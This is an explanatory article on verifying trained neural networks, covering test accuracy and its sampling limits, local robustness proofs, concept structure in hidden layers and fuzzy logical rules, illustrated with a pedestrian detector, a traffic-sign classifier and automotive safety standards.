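# Checking a trained neural network: test accuracy, local robustness, concept structure in hidden layers, and fuzzy logical rules

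## What can be checked about a trained neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it may take the pixel values of a photograph and return a score for each kind of traffic sign. Training adjusts the function's constants over many examples until its outputs agree closely with answers that people have supplied. The constants then stay fixed, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Anyone who has to vouch for the network, such as its maker, a buyer or a safety authority, must find out which statements about this fixed function are true. A computer can settle some of these statements in seconds. Nobody knows how to write others down precisely, including the most natural one, that the network is correct.

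### The network as a fixed function

A network consists of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a layer by a matrix A of weights, a vector b of constants called biases, and an activation function f. The layer turns its input x into f(Ax + b). The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the network is a chain of functions. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, or neuron. A popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

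Two of Bollig's examples are small enough to work by hand. Both have two inputs, a hidden layer of three ReLU units and a single output. One of them computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

For the input (5, 3), the hidden units give 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5. A little algebra shows that this network always outputs the larger of its two inputs. The numbers 2, 3 and 0 are the hidden layer's activations for this input. They are the coordinates of a point, (2, 3, 0), in a three-dimensional space called the layer's latent space. A layer with a thousand units has a thousand-dimensional latent space, and every input corresponds to a point in it.

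Bollig's other network has the same layout, but its weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, look much more like the result of training, and it is far from obvious what the network computes. It gives 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). The network seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs, but three values are not enough to establish this.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It usually computes one score per class, then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ divided by the sum of these terms over all classes. For example, scores of 4 for "stop", 2 for "no entry" and 1 for "give way" become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Engineers read these values as the network's confidence in each class and take the class with the largest value as its answer.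 The formula does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.84 are right 84% of the time.

### A pedestrian detector and a traffic-sign classifier

Two networks serve as examples throughout. One is a pedestrian detector from Schwalbe (2022), *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis on safety evidence for camera-based driving systems. The network receives single high-resolution images of city traffic and outputs boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Other software estimates distances and tracks the boxes over time, and a final component decides whether to brake. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them, and a false alarm can make the car brake sharply in front of the traffic behind it. The detector is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small set of weights at every position in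 the image, and its hidden activations therefore form a coarse map of the scene. It should obey the rule "a body part belongs to a person", which means it should detect a person wherever there is an arm or a head.

The other example is a traffic-sign classifier, which takes a picture of one sign and outputs a class. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three such networks, which Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan contributed to a yearly contest between verification programs. The networks were trained on German road signs in 43 classes. The largest takes images of 64 by 64 pixels and has 1,775,264 constants, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory. It correctly classifies 96.45% of the German test images and 81.50% of a set of Chinese signs from classes the two countries share. The rule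 for this example is "red and octagonal implies stop sign".

### Properties and specifications

A property is a statement about a network's behaviour or internals that is true or false, or true to a degree. A specification is a property written precisely enough for a program to check it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the network's output must meet an output condition whenever its input meets an input condition. For example, "The classifier should cope with slightly noisy pictures" is too vague for a program to check. A specification could require the answer "stop" for every image in which each pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, differs by at most 3 from the corresponding value in a particular photograph of a stop sign.

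Four kinds of property matter here:

- Accuracy is the share of labelled test inputs for which the network's answer is right, as in "the traffic-sign classifier names at least 95% of the German test images correctly".
- Local robustness means that the output class stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of one given input, as in the stop-sign specification above.
- Concept structure is the arrangement of features that people can name within a hidden layer's latent space; in the pedestrian detector, "arm" should lie nearer to "leg" than to "street lamp".
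- A fuzzy logical rule connects several such features and holds to a degree between 0 and 1, so that "a body part belongs to a person" might score 0.9 on one street scene and 0.2 on another.

Accuracy and local robustness concern only a network's inputs and outputs. But before one can formulate a claim about where "arm" lies in latent space, one has to find out which activations go with arms.

### Testing, falsification, verification and monitoring

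There are several ways to check a property, and they allow the tester to conclude different things. For example, suppose the maker of Bollig's small, opaque network states that its output always lies within 1 of the larger input.

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and looking at the results. On the three inputs above, the output misses the larger input by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.21, so all three tests pass and the property holds for those inputs. If the inputs had been a large random sample from the conditions of use, the tester could also estimate how often the property holds in those conditions. Neither kind of test shows whether the property holds for a particular untested input.

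Falsification is a deliberate search for an input that violates the property. All three test inputs were positive, so negative numbers are a sensible place to look. For (−10, −20), the network outputs about 10.06, but the larger number is −10. This counterexample proves that the maker's statement is false. If the search had found no counterexample, the statement could still have been false, because the search may have looked in the wrong places.

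Formal verification is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The maker might make a weaker claim, that the output is within 1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. There are infinitely many such inputs, but each ReLU unit has only two modes, passing its number on or giving zero. The square of allowed inputs therefore splits into regions, here three of them, and within each region the network is a linear formula. The gap between the output and the larger input is also linear there, so it is greatest at a corner of some region. The worst corner is (10, 0), where the output is 10.85, a gap of 0.85, so the weaker claim is true for every input in the square.

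*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that programs that verify larger networks generally search for a counterexample, as falsification does. Unlike falsification, they can also show that none exists, but this takes a great deal of computation. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that even simple input-output properties lead to NP-hard problems, for which no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. Testing can't guarantee that no counterexample exists, but it works on any network that one can run.

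A monitor runs alongside the network while it is in use and raises an alarm when a property fails on the current input. In Schwalbe's braking system, the monitor sends its result to the component that makes the final decision. It checks one image at a time, after the network has produced its output, so it can limit the harm from an error but cannot show in advance that errors will be rare. It also has to work without the correct answer, because no one labels the images while the car is driving. Rules are useful here because they can flag a suspicious result, such as an arm with no person attached, without knowing what the image contains.

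### Sound and complete verifiers

A verification program, or verifier, is sound if it never calls a false property proved, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Unsoundness is the more serious failure. *FAME* (2026), which uses verifiers to explain individual outputs, notes that a sound but incomplete method returns "don't know" on some true properties.

The little network's output never exceeds 11 on the square from 0 to 10, as proved above. A quick method might find the largest value of each hidden unit separately and add up their contributions, which gives an upper limit of 20.8. This limit is correct but too high to show that the output never exceeds 11, because one hidden unit is largest at (0, 10) and another at (10, 0), and no input is at both points. The method is still sound, because its result is inconclusive rather than false.

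Even a complete verifier, which can settle every question given enough time, may not finish within a practical time limit. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 local-robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. For the hardest of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14%.

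A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. The competition's organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, yet Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen entrants with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The count is 1 for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for Agate, which its developer describes as an early version. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, as the organisers did. A report of "proved" without an accompanying proof can't be checked as quickly, and requiring verifiers to supply proofs is still a longer-term goal of the competition.

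Even a correct proof covers only the function given to the verifier, which may differ slightly from the one the deployed system computes. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) note in *The CAISAR Platform* that deployed systems often rescale an image before it reaches the network, in code that the specification leaves out. They also note that most verification tools state properties in exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers.

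### Why ordinary software checks do not carry over

Engineers have long tested and monitored ordinary programs and proved properties of them, but they relied on things that a trained network lacks.

The quantities in an ordinary program have names, so a reviewer who finds a variable for the distance to the nearest obstacle can ask whether the code treats it sensibly. The input of the traffic-sign classifier is a grid of pixel values, and no single pixel means "red" or "octagonal". The hidden activations have no names either, and Schwalbe observes that one unit commonly helps encode several pieces of information. Only the outputs have labels, and these are few because labelling training images is expensive. The pedestrian detector has an output for persons but none for arms, so its outputs alone are not enough to check the rule "a body part belongs to a person". Someone must first recover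 "arm" from the hidden layers, for instance with a small added classifier called a concept model.

Testers of ordinary software also assume that similar inputs behave alike, so that one test can stand for a whole range. This assumption fails for neural networks. Huang and colleagues show a picture of a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a single pixel is changed. Checking which lines of code the tests reach does not help much, because a simple layered network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image.

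The largest gap is the lack of a specification of what the program should do. Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a network to recognise one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in a standing posture is a fair start, but it excludes a person in a wheelchair, and "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same problem with stop signs, whose possible positions, shapes and colours are hard to express in logic, and proposes training a second network to serve as the definition. This makes the property checkable, but it requires trusting the second network.

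People have examples instead of a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is a poor substitute because it is finite and may not be representative, whereas a specification covers every input that meets its condition. The lack of a specification is also why research on verification has concentrated on local robustness, which requires only that the answer stay the same near a given image and can be checked without defining a stop sign.

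To estimate how much of conventional practice is lost, Salay and Czarnecki also judged which verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, remain usable. They gave more weight to methods that the standard recommends more strongly. If engineers can read the implementation but have no specification, about half of the methods of each kind remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. The 26% figure needs careful interpretation because "verification" in the standard includes walkthroughs and inspections, in which people read the code. A mathematical proof has different requirements. The one above used every weight in Bollig's network but did not require anyone to say what a hidden unit stood for.

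## Turning a requirement into a statement that can be checked

Safety engineers begin with requirements in ordinary words. One requirement for the pedestrian detector is "do not miss a half-hidden pedestrian", such as someone stepping out from behind a parked car. No program can check this sentence as it stands. Someone first has to decide how much of a person must be out of sight, which streets and weather the requirement covers, how many misses are tolerable, and how a computer should recognise each thing that the sentence mentions. Different decisions lead to different properties, for example (with invented numbers):

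- Accuracy: on 1,000 labelled street images in which an object covers at least half of a pedestrian, the detector finds the pedestrian in at least 980.
- Local robustness: in one particular image of this kind, the detector still finds the pedestrian if every pixel value changes by at most 3.
- Concept structure: the hidden layers encode "head" and "arm" clearly enough for a small added classifier to find them.
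- Fuzzy logical rule: "wherever there is a head or an arm, there is a person" has a truth value of at least 0.9 on every test image.

Each property leaves out part of the requirement. A detector could pass the accuracy check but still miss people behind delivery vans if the test images contain no vans. It could also detect a pedestrian despite tiny pixel changes but miss the same pedestrian when the sun comes out.

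### Where requirements come from

In the car industry, such a requirement usually belongs to a safety case, which Schwalbe describes as a conclusive argument with documented evidence. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) sketches one for neural networks. Its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. Engineers break this claim down by hazard, then by the network faults that could lead to each hazard, then by the methods for finding those faults. At the lowest level, they need evidence that the network performs safely on a representative test set (accuracy), that it withstands the relevant small input changes (robustness), and that it uses the correct concepts and relations (concept structure and rules).

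Which standard applies depends on why the detector might fail. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO states in the current draft that it does not address nominal performance. A detector that runs exactly as built but is poor at detecting people behind cars has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such shortcomings because it deals with the safety of the intended function. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how the three fit together. Engineers pass safety requirements down from the vehicle to the AI system, where ISO/PAS 8800 applies. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should also derive requirements from a definition of the input space, from safety analyses and from shortcomings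 that appear in operation.

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which is not specific to cars, explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness. In one of its examples, a network that recognises a car in a photograph must still recognise it when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees.

Several of these documents are changing. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies, but ISO is preparing a third edition. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which includes the requirements for verification, began on October 14, 2026. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026), a list of new projects, includes February 2026 proposals for one part on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements. The robustness standard from ISO/IEC (2023) remains current.

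### When a concept matters to the task

To make "half-hidden" checkable, engineers have to know which features of a scene should change the detector's answer. Schwalbe offers two definitions for this. They start from the task, which maps each input to its correct output, and a concept whose value can differ between inputs, such as "face", which may be present or absent.

A task is not invariant to a concept if two inputs can differ only in that concept but have substantially different correct outputs. Schwalbe's example is that pedestrian detection is not invariant to faces. If a face is added above a parked car in an image of a street with no pedestrians, the image now shows someone standing behind the car, so the correct output changes.

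A concept is relevant to the task if the task is not invariant to it and the correct output depends causally on it. It is irrelevant if the correct output is uncorrelated with it.

These definitions describe the correct answers, but they can also show that the network makes a mistake. If the presence of a face never affects the detector's output, the detector gives the same answer for both pictures of the parked car. The correct answers differ, so at least one of the detector's answers is wrong.

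Street lamps fit neither definition. Pedestrians often wait near lamps, so lamps correlate with the correct output and do not count as irrelevant. But erasing a lamp from a picture does not remove any pedestrians, so lamps are not relevant either. Schwalbe nevertheless treats them as a feature that the detector should ignore. This is sensible because a detector that relies on lamps may miss people at crossings without lamps. The more useful test is whether changing the concept alone would change the correct answer.

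### Five types of requirement

Schwalbe distinguishes five types of requirement. Three concern the information in the hidden layers, and two concern what the network does with it.

The most basic requirement is that the hidden layers encode the relevant concepts. If they contain no information about faces, the detector can't react to the face above the parked car. Schwalbe and Schels give the example of a network that classifies speed limit signs, which has to detect digits and tell them apart.

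The encoding should also respect known similarities in appearance or behaviour. Arms and legs are similar in both respects, since both are limbs and both can suddenly reach out and make the person take up more space, which eyes can't do. This requirement can be checked by comparing three concepts. If "arm" is more similar to "leg" than to "eye", the same should hold for their representations in latent space. An encoding would get behaviour wrong if it represented a backpack as part of a person's back instead of as an object that can move independently.

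Features that should not affect the answer, such as lamps or distance from the camera, should not bias the encoding. If the detector represents the legs of nearby and distant people differently, it may detect nearby people more reliably.

The rules the network has learned should be sensible. To check this, someone has to extract the rules in readable form and inspect them. They might find that the detector recognizes the typical parts of a body but does not account for how many there are or how they connect. Such a detector might draw a single box around two people, even though one person does not usually have more than two legs.

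The network should also obey rules that people state in advance, such as "persons usually do not fly". Schwalbe gives such rules degrees of truth because they can have exceptions, such as protesters hanging from bridges. Schwalbe and Schels suggest taking rules from physical laws, hierarchies ("children and adults are pedestrians") and safety limits, for example that detection must not depend on the colour of someone's clothes.

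The half-hidden pedestrian fits this last type of requirement. Schwalbe writes a simplified rule for eyes, which should hold for every image i and every pixel position p:

IsEye(p, i) → IsPerson(p, i)

The rule is that a pixel that belongs to an eye also belongs to a person. The detector outputs IsPerson but not IsEye, so a concept model can be used to look for eyes in the detector's hidden layers. If the detector has learned nothing about eyes, IsEye may be false everywhere. The rule would then hold in every image, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore also check that the hidden layers encode eyes.

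### The embedding gap

Verifiers accept statements about vectors of numbers, whereas requirements are about metres, switches and people. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting proofs about the two. They divide a safety proof into three steps:

1. Prove that the whole system is safe if the component that the network implements has a certain property in real-world terms.
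2. Prove that any network with a certain numerical property gives the component this real-world property.
3. Prove that the actual network has the numerical property.

One example is a car that must never leave a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A small network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and computes c, a change in the car's sideways velocity.

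A calculation turns this requirement into a property of the network. In each step, the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind. If the sensor were exact and the wind constant, the car would repeat its last move, x − y, plus the correction c, so its next position would be x + (x − y) + c, or 2x − y + c. The change in the wind can shift this by up to 1, and the sensor errors by up to another 0.75, because the error in x counts twice. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, so the car stays on the road if 2x − y + c lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The network must satisfy this condition for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the edges of the road plus the sensor error.

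The software rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1 before passing it to the network, so x becomes a = (x + 4)/8 and y becomes b = (y + 4)/8. The verifier therefore has to prove that 16a − 8b − 4 + c lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625. This is the same property, but a road-safety expert would struggle to recognise it in this form.

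Daggitt and colleagues report that engineers currently write such a specification three times, once each for the training software, the verifier and the proof about the whole system, and can only judge informally whether the versions agree. In their language, Vehicle, an engineer writes the property once, in metres, and a compiler produces the other versions. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the approach to let engineers choose which program they use to complete the proof about the whole system.

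Translation can also introduce meaningless inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) considers an input whose only values are "yes" and "no", which the network receives as 0 and 1. A verifier can treat these as separate cases, but each additional case greatly increases the computation needed for the proof. The usual solution is to allow every number from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

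Rescaling the car's readings or an image's pixel values takes one line of arithmetic, but no one has a formula for which grids of pixels show a half-hidden pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues add that in most cases the inputs a network will encounter in use have no precise definition either. The most common substitute is a set of small regions around known images, which leads to local robustness. To check a rule about stop signs or arms, testers need a second network or a concept model to recognise them.

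### What each check needs

The four kinds of property require different information:

| Property | Labels | Weights or activations | A judgement about which inputs mean the same | Named concepts inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, for every test input | No | No | No |
| Local robustness | Only to confirm that the original answer is right | Weights for a proof; a search can manage without them | Yes, to choose the distance measure and the radius | No |
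| Concept structure | Yes, for the concepts | Activations | No, but a judgement about which concepts are similar | Yes |
| Fuzzy logical rule | Only to train a model for a concept that the network does not output | Activations, if that model reads the hidden layers | No | Only if neither the network's output nor a separate model supplies the concepts |

Huang and colleagues define a robustness failure as a network giving different answers for two similar images that a person would classify the same way. No one can ask a person about every possible image, so testers assume that all images within a small distance of a given image mean the same thing. This judgement about inputs is easy to overlook. It is reasonable if each pixel value changes by at most 3 on the scale from 0 to 255. It fails at 128, because changes of that size can turn any photograph into a uniform grey. The same grey image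 would then lie within the allowed distance of both a stop sign and a no-entry sign, so no classifier could name both signs correctly and be robust around both.

### Whether a check needs knowledge of the internals

The table shows that some checks don't require knowing what the network's internals mean. To measure accuracy, a tester only compares outputs with labels. A robustness proof, like the one about Bollig's small network, uses the weights only as numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a geometric property, which doesn't depend on what the data mean. The labels and the choice of radius draw on people's knowledge of the images, not of the hidden units.

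The rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" is harder to check because the traffic-sign classifier has no output for "red" or "octagonal". However, a separate model can detect red octagons in the image, so the tester can compare the outputs of two networks without interpreting the classifier's hidden layers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* recommends training the separate model on different data, and preferably giving it a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. It also suggests that inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide these models.

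A separate model and a concept model test different things. Suppose the pedestrian detector has learned nothing about arms and overlooks a person whose arm is visible behind a van. A concept model may find no arm in the hidden layers, so the check reports no broken rule. A separate arm detector can find the arm in the picture and expose the mistake. If the concept model does find the arm, it shows that the detector had useful information and still missed the person. The separate model can't show that.

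Testers can also investigate some of Schwalbe's requirements about hidden layers using only the network's inputs and outputs. They can find out whether lamps bias the detector by comparing how often it misses pedestrians at crossings with and without lamps. They need named concepts inside the network only when the property is about the latent space itself, as in "arm lies nearer to leg than to eye".

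A more careful version of the claim is that testers who don't understand the network's internals can compute these results but can't say what a passed check means. Schwalbe and Schels come close to this position when they argue that a safety case requires evidence of a sensible internal structure because street images are so complex. For example, one pedestrian detector might recognise bodies while another relies heavily on lamps. If nearly all the pedestrians in the test images stand near lamps, the two may have the same accuracy. Both may also pass every robustness check, because changing pixel values by 3 does not remove a lamp. Yet the lamp-dependent detector could miss many people on a road without lamps.

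This example shows that a network can test well and still have a serious fault. Looking inside the network can reveal the fault, but so would testing it on photographs of pedestrians far from any lamp. A tester has to suspect lamps before either collecting those photographs or training a concept model for "lamp". A concept model also leaves it uncertain whether the detector relies on lamps, because a hidden layer may contain information that the network never uses for its output. If the test images are a random sample from the conditions of use, the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for those conditions, whatever the detector relies on. The argument for looking inside the network is strongest when the conditions change or the sample is unrepresentative, and both are likely for street traffic.

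For some networks, engineers can understand what a passed check means without knowing what the hidden units represent. If a verifier proves the property of the crosswind controller, the car in the model stays on the road as long as the assumptions about wind and sensor hold. This is clear because the controller's inputs and output are physical quantities. ISO/IEC similarly note that engineers can state properties for all valid inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because each input has a meaning, but that this is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, have none. The reasons for examining the hidden layers are therefore much stronger for the pedestrian detector than for the controller. Even for the detector, Schwalbe and Schels list testing, robustness and internal structure as separate branches of the safety argument, and the evidence for the first two does not depend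 on the third.

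## Measuring accuracy on test data

Someone who buys the traffic-sign classifier wants to know how often it will be right on the road, on images that nobody has labelled. Test accuracy is useful mainly as an estimate of accuracy on this much larger population of images.

### Sampling error and rare failures

Suppose the tester draws 10,000 images at random from the population, each independently of the others, and the classifier names 9,500 of them correctly. Another random draw would have given a slightly different result. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of images, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

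p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here the square root is √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or about 0.0022, so the interval is 95% plus or minus 0.43 percentage points. If many testers repeated the procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

The formula is useless if the classifier makes no mistakes on the test set, because the interval then has zero width. The tester can instead find the highest true failure rate q that would still give a run without failures at least a 5% chance. The chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when q is about 3/n. After 10,000 images without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

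To show in this way that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million images without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the earlier results are for a different function.

### Unrepresentative and reused test sets

The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. It assumes that the images come from the population of interest, and a change of population can affect accuracy far more than sampling does. For instance, the traffic-sign classifier was about 15 percentage points less accurate on Chinese signs than on German ones.

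Even a careful attempt to sample the same population can fail. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have long used its 50,000 validation images as a test set. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images, called ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and the same kind of paid online workers. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The model with the highest original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

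Sampling error could not explain this, since it was at most about 1 point. Reuse of the old test set did not seem to be the main cause either. For years, researchers had chosen between models by their scores on the same images, which favours models that happen to suit those images. If this were the main cause, later models should have lost more accuracy, because they came after more rounds of selection, but they lost slightly less. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones.

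Reusing a test set can still mislead, especially if the set is small. Suppose 20 versions of a network all have a true accuracy of 95% and make their mistakes independently. On 500 images, the best of them will typically score nearly 97%. Before reporting that version's accuracy, a tester should measure it again on images not used to choose it.

### Wrong labels

Measured accuracy is the rate at which the network's predictions agree with the labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong and measured accuracy is 95%, the true accuracy on those images could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. Adding more images with the same share of wrong labels does not narrow this range.

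Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged suspicious labels by comparing them with a model's predictions, and five online workers then examined each flagged example. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. For ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 images and the workers rejected 2,916 of the labels, or nearly 6% of the validation set. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, a minimum because the workers checked only flagged examples.

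A complete check found about twice as many errors in ImageNet. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images with help from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

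Correcting the labels raised measured accuracy much more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image classifier trained on labelled images, stayed at about 91%. Yet on 2,763 single-class images that were originally mislabelled, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. A likely reason is that classifiers trained on ImageNet learn its labelling patterns, including mistakes that the old labels counted as correct.

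Labels also account for some of the lost accuracy on ImageNetV2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to images with several valid objects, where a model can correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images have wrong labels.

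The problem gets worse when testers build a test set from images that models get wrong, because a wrong label makes a right answer look like a failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the 10,980 images in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of this kind, have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for errors in the estimation method. A car maker that builds a "difficult cases" test from its detector's apparent misses should therefore check the labels first.

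### Frames from the same video

Images of street traffic usually come from video, so they are not independent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* similarly notes that a model that is weak on some feature of a scene will probably stay weak as the scene continues.

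Suppose 10,000 frames come from 100 clips of 100 frames each. If m is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between results in the same clip, n frames carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 198 independent ones, so the interval around an accuracy of 95% is plus or minus 3 percentage points instead of 0.43. If there are no failures, it is more cautious to count clips than frames. A hundred clips without a failure show only that fewer than about 3% of clips contain a failure.

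Testers should also put all frames from one clip in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise, the test contains scenes nearly identical to ones in the training data, and the measured accuracy will be too high.

### Accuracy by subgroup

A detector can have a high overall accuracy and still do badly on people who are especially at risk. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are half hidden at night. If the detector finds 80 of these and 9,420 of the others, it finds 95% overall but only 80% of the half-hidden group. The figure for the smaller group is also much less certain, with a margin of error of plus or minus 7.8 points. To reduce this margin to 1 point, the tester would need about 6,100 such people. They are rare in ordinary driving, so the tester has to look for them deliberately, and then weight each group by its real frequency when calculating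 the overall accuracy.

How often a detector misses pedestrians depends heavily on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares the miss rates of several detectors with and without particular joints hidden. The miss rate was higher by an average of 21.1 percentage points when joints in the lower body were hidden, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. This makes the requirement about half-hidden pedestrians harder to meet, because a parked car typically hides the legs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) uses images in which every pixel has a label to separate people hidden by objects from people hidden by other pedestrians.

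Size and lighting are other obvious ways to divide the data, but a weakness may appear only in a combination of features that nobody thought to check. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) cut each pedestrian out of the image and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to assign descriptions such as "adult" or "dark clothing". A program then searched for large groups with high error rates, checking up to two features at a time.

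CLIP's labeling mistakes can make a detector seem more accurate on a weak group than it is. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people in dark clothes and 5% of people in bright clothes. If 30% of the people CLIP labels as dark-clothed are really in bright clothes, the group's observed miss rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated CLIP's reliability by checking 60 examples per description by hand, then reversed this calculation to recover the true rate. The correction assumes that the detector's mistakes don't depend on CLIP's, but the researchers' experiments showed that this isn't always true.

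One test of the method used a classifier that should recognise a person in every one of 202,599 portraits. The classifier succeeded on 94.4% of them but failed on 69% of the women in hats, often labelling them "artifact" instead. CLIP's uncorrected descriptions gave an estimated failure rate of 38% for this group, and the correction raised the estimate to 61%.

One pedestrian detector was tested on American driving scenes, many of them at night. It missed about 22% of the pedestrians in the worst of the five top-ranked groups, compared with about 6% overall. That group contained 14% of the pedestrians. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of weak groups for this detector and for another model tested on German street scenes. The results don't cover people who took up few pixels. The researchers removed them before the search, partly because small size is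 so strongly linked to misses that it would have dominated the search.

Automatic searches also find groups that look weak by chance. Searching nine two-valued features singly and in pairs gives 162 groups. If each has a 5% chance of looking weak through bad luck, about eight will. Testers should confirm a suspected weakness on new images before acting on it.

The search can find only weaknesses that its list of features can describe. Other methods, such as Spotlight, need no list. Spotlight groups images by their activations in the network's final layers, and nobody has to know what those activations mean. In the portrait trial, it found a group of 4,050 images with an error rate of 92%, but someone still had to work out what the images had in common, which Gannamaneni and colleagues found hard.

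A simulator avoids both the labelling and the shortage of rare cases. The Lamarr Institute placed a simulated pedestrian at many positions in one street scene and measured how well a network detected it at each. The network did better at close range, but its performance was not symmetrical, so distance was not the only factor. Such a test can cover any number of positions, but it only measures performance on simulated images.

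### Consistency across similar questions

Average accuracy does not show how reliably a system does the same kind of task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this reliability in 18 large language models, using 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

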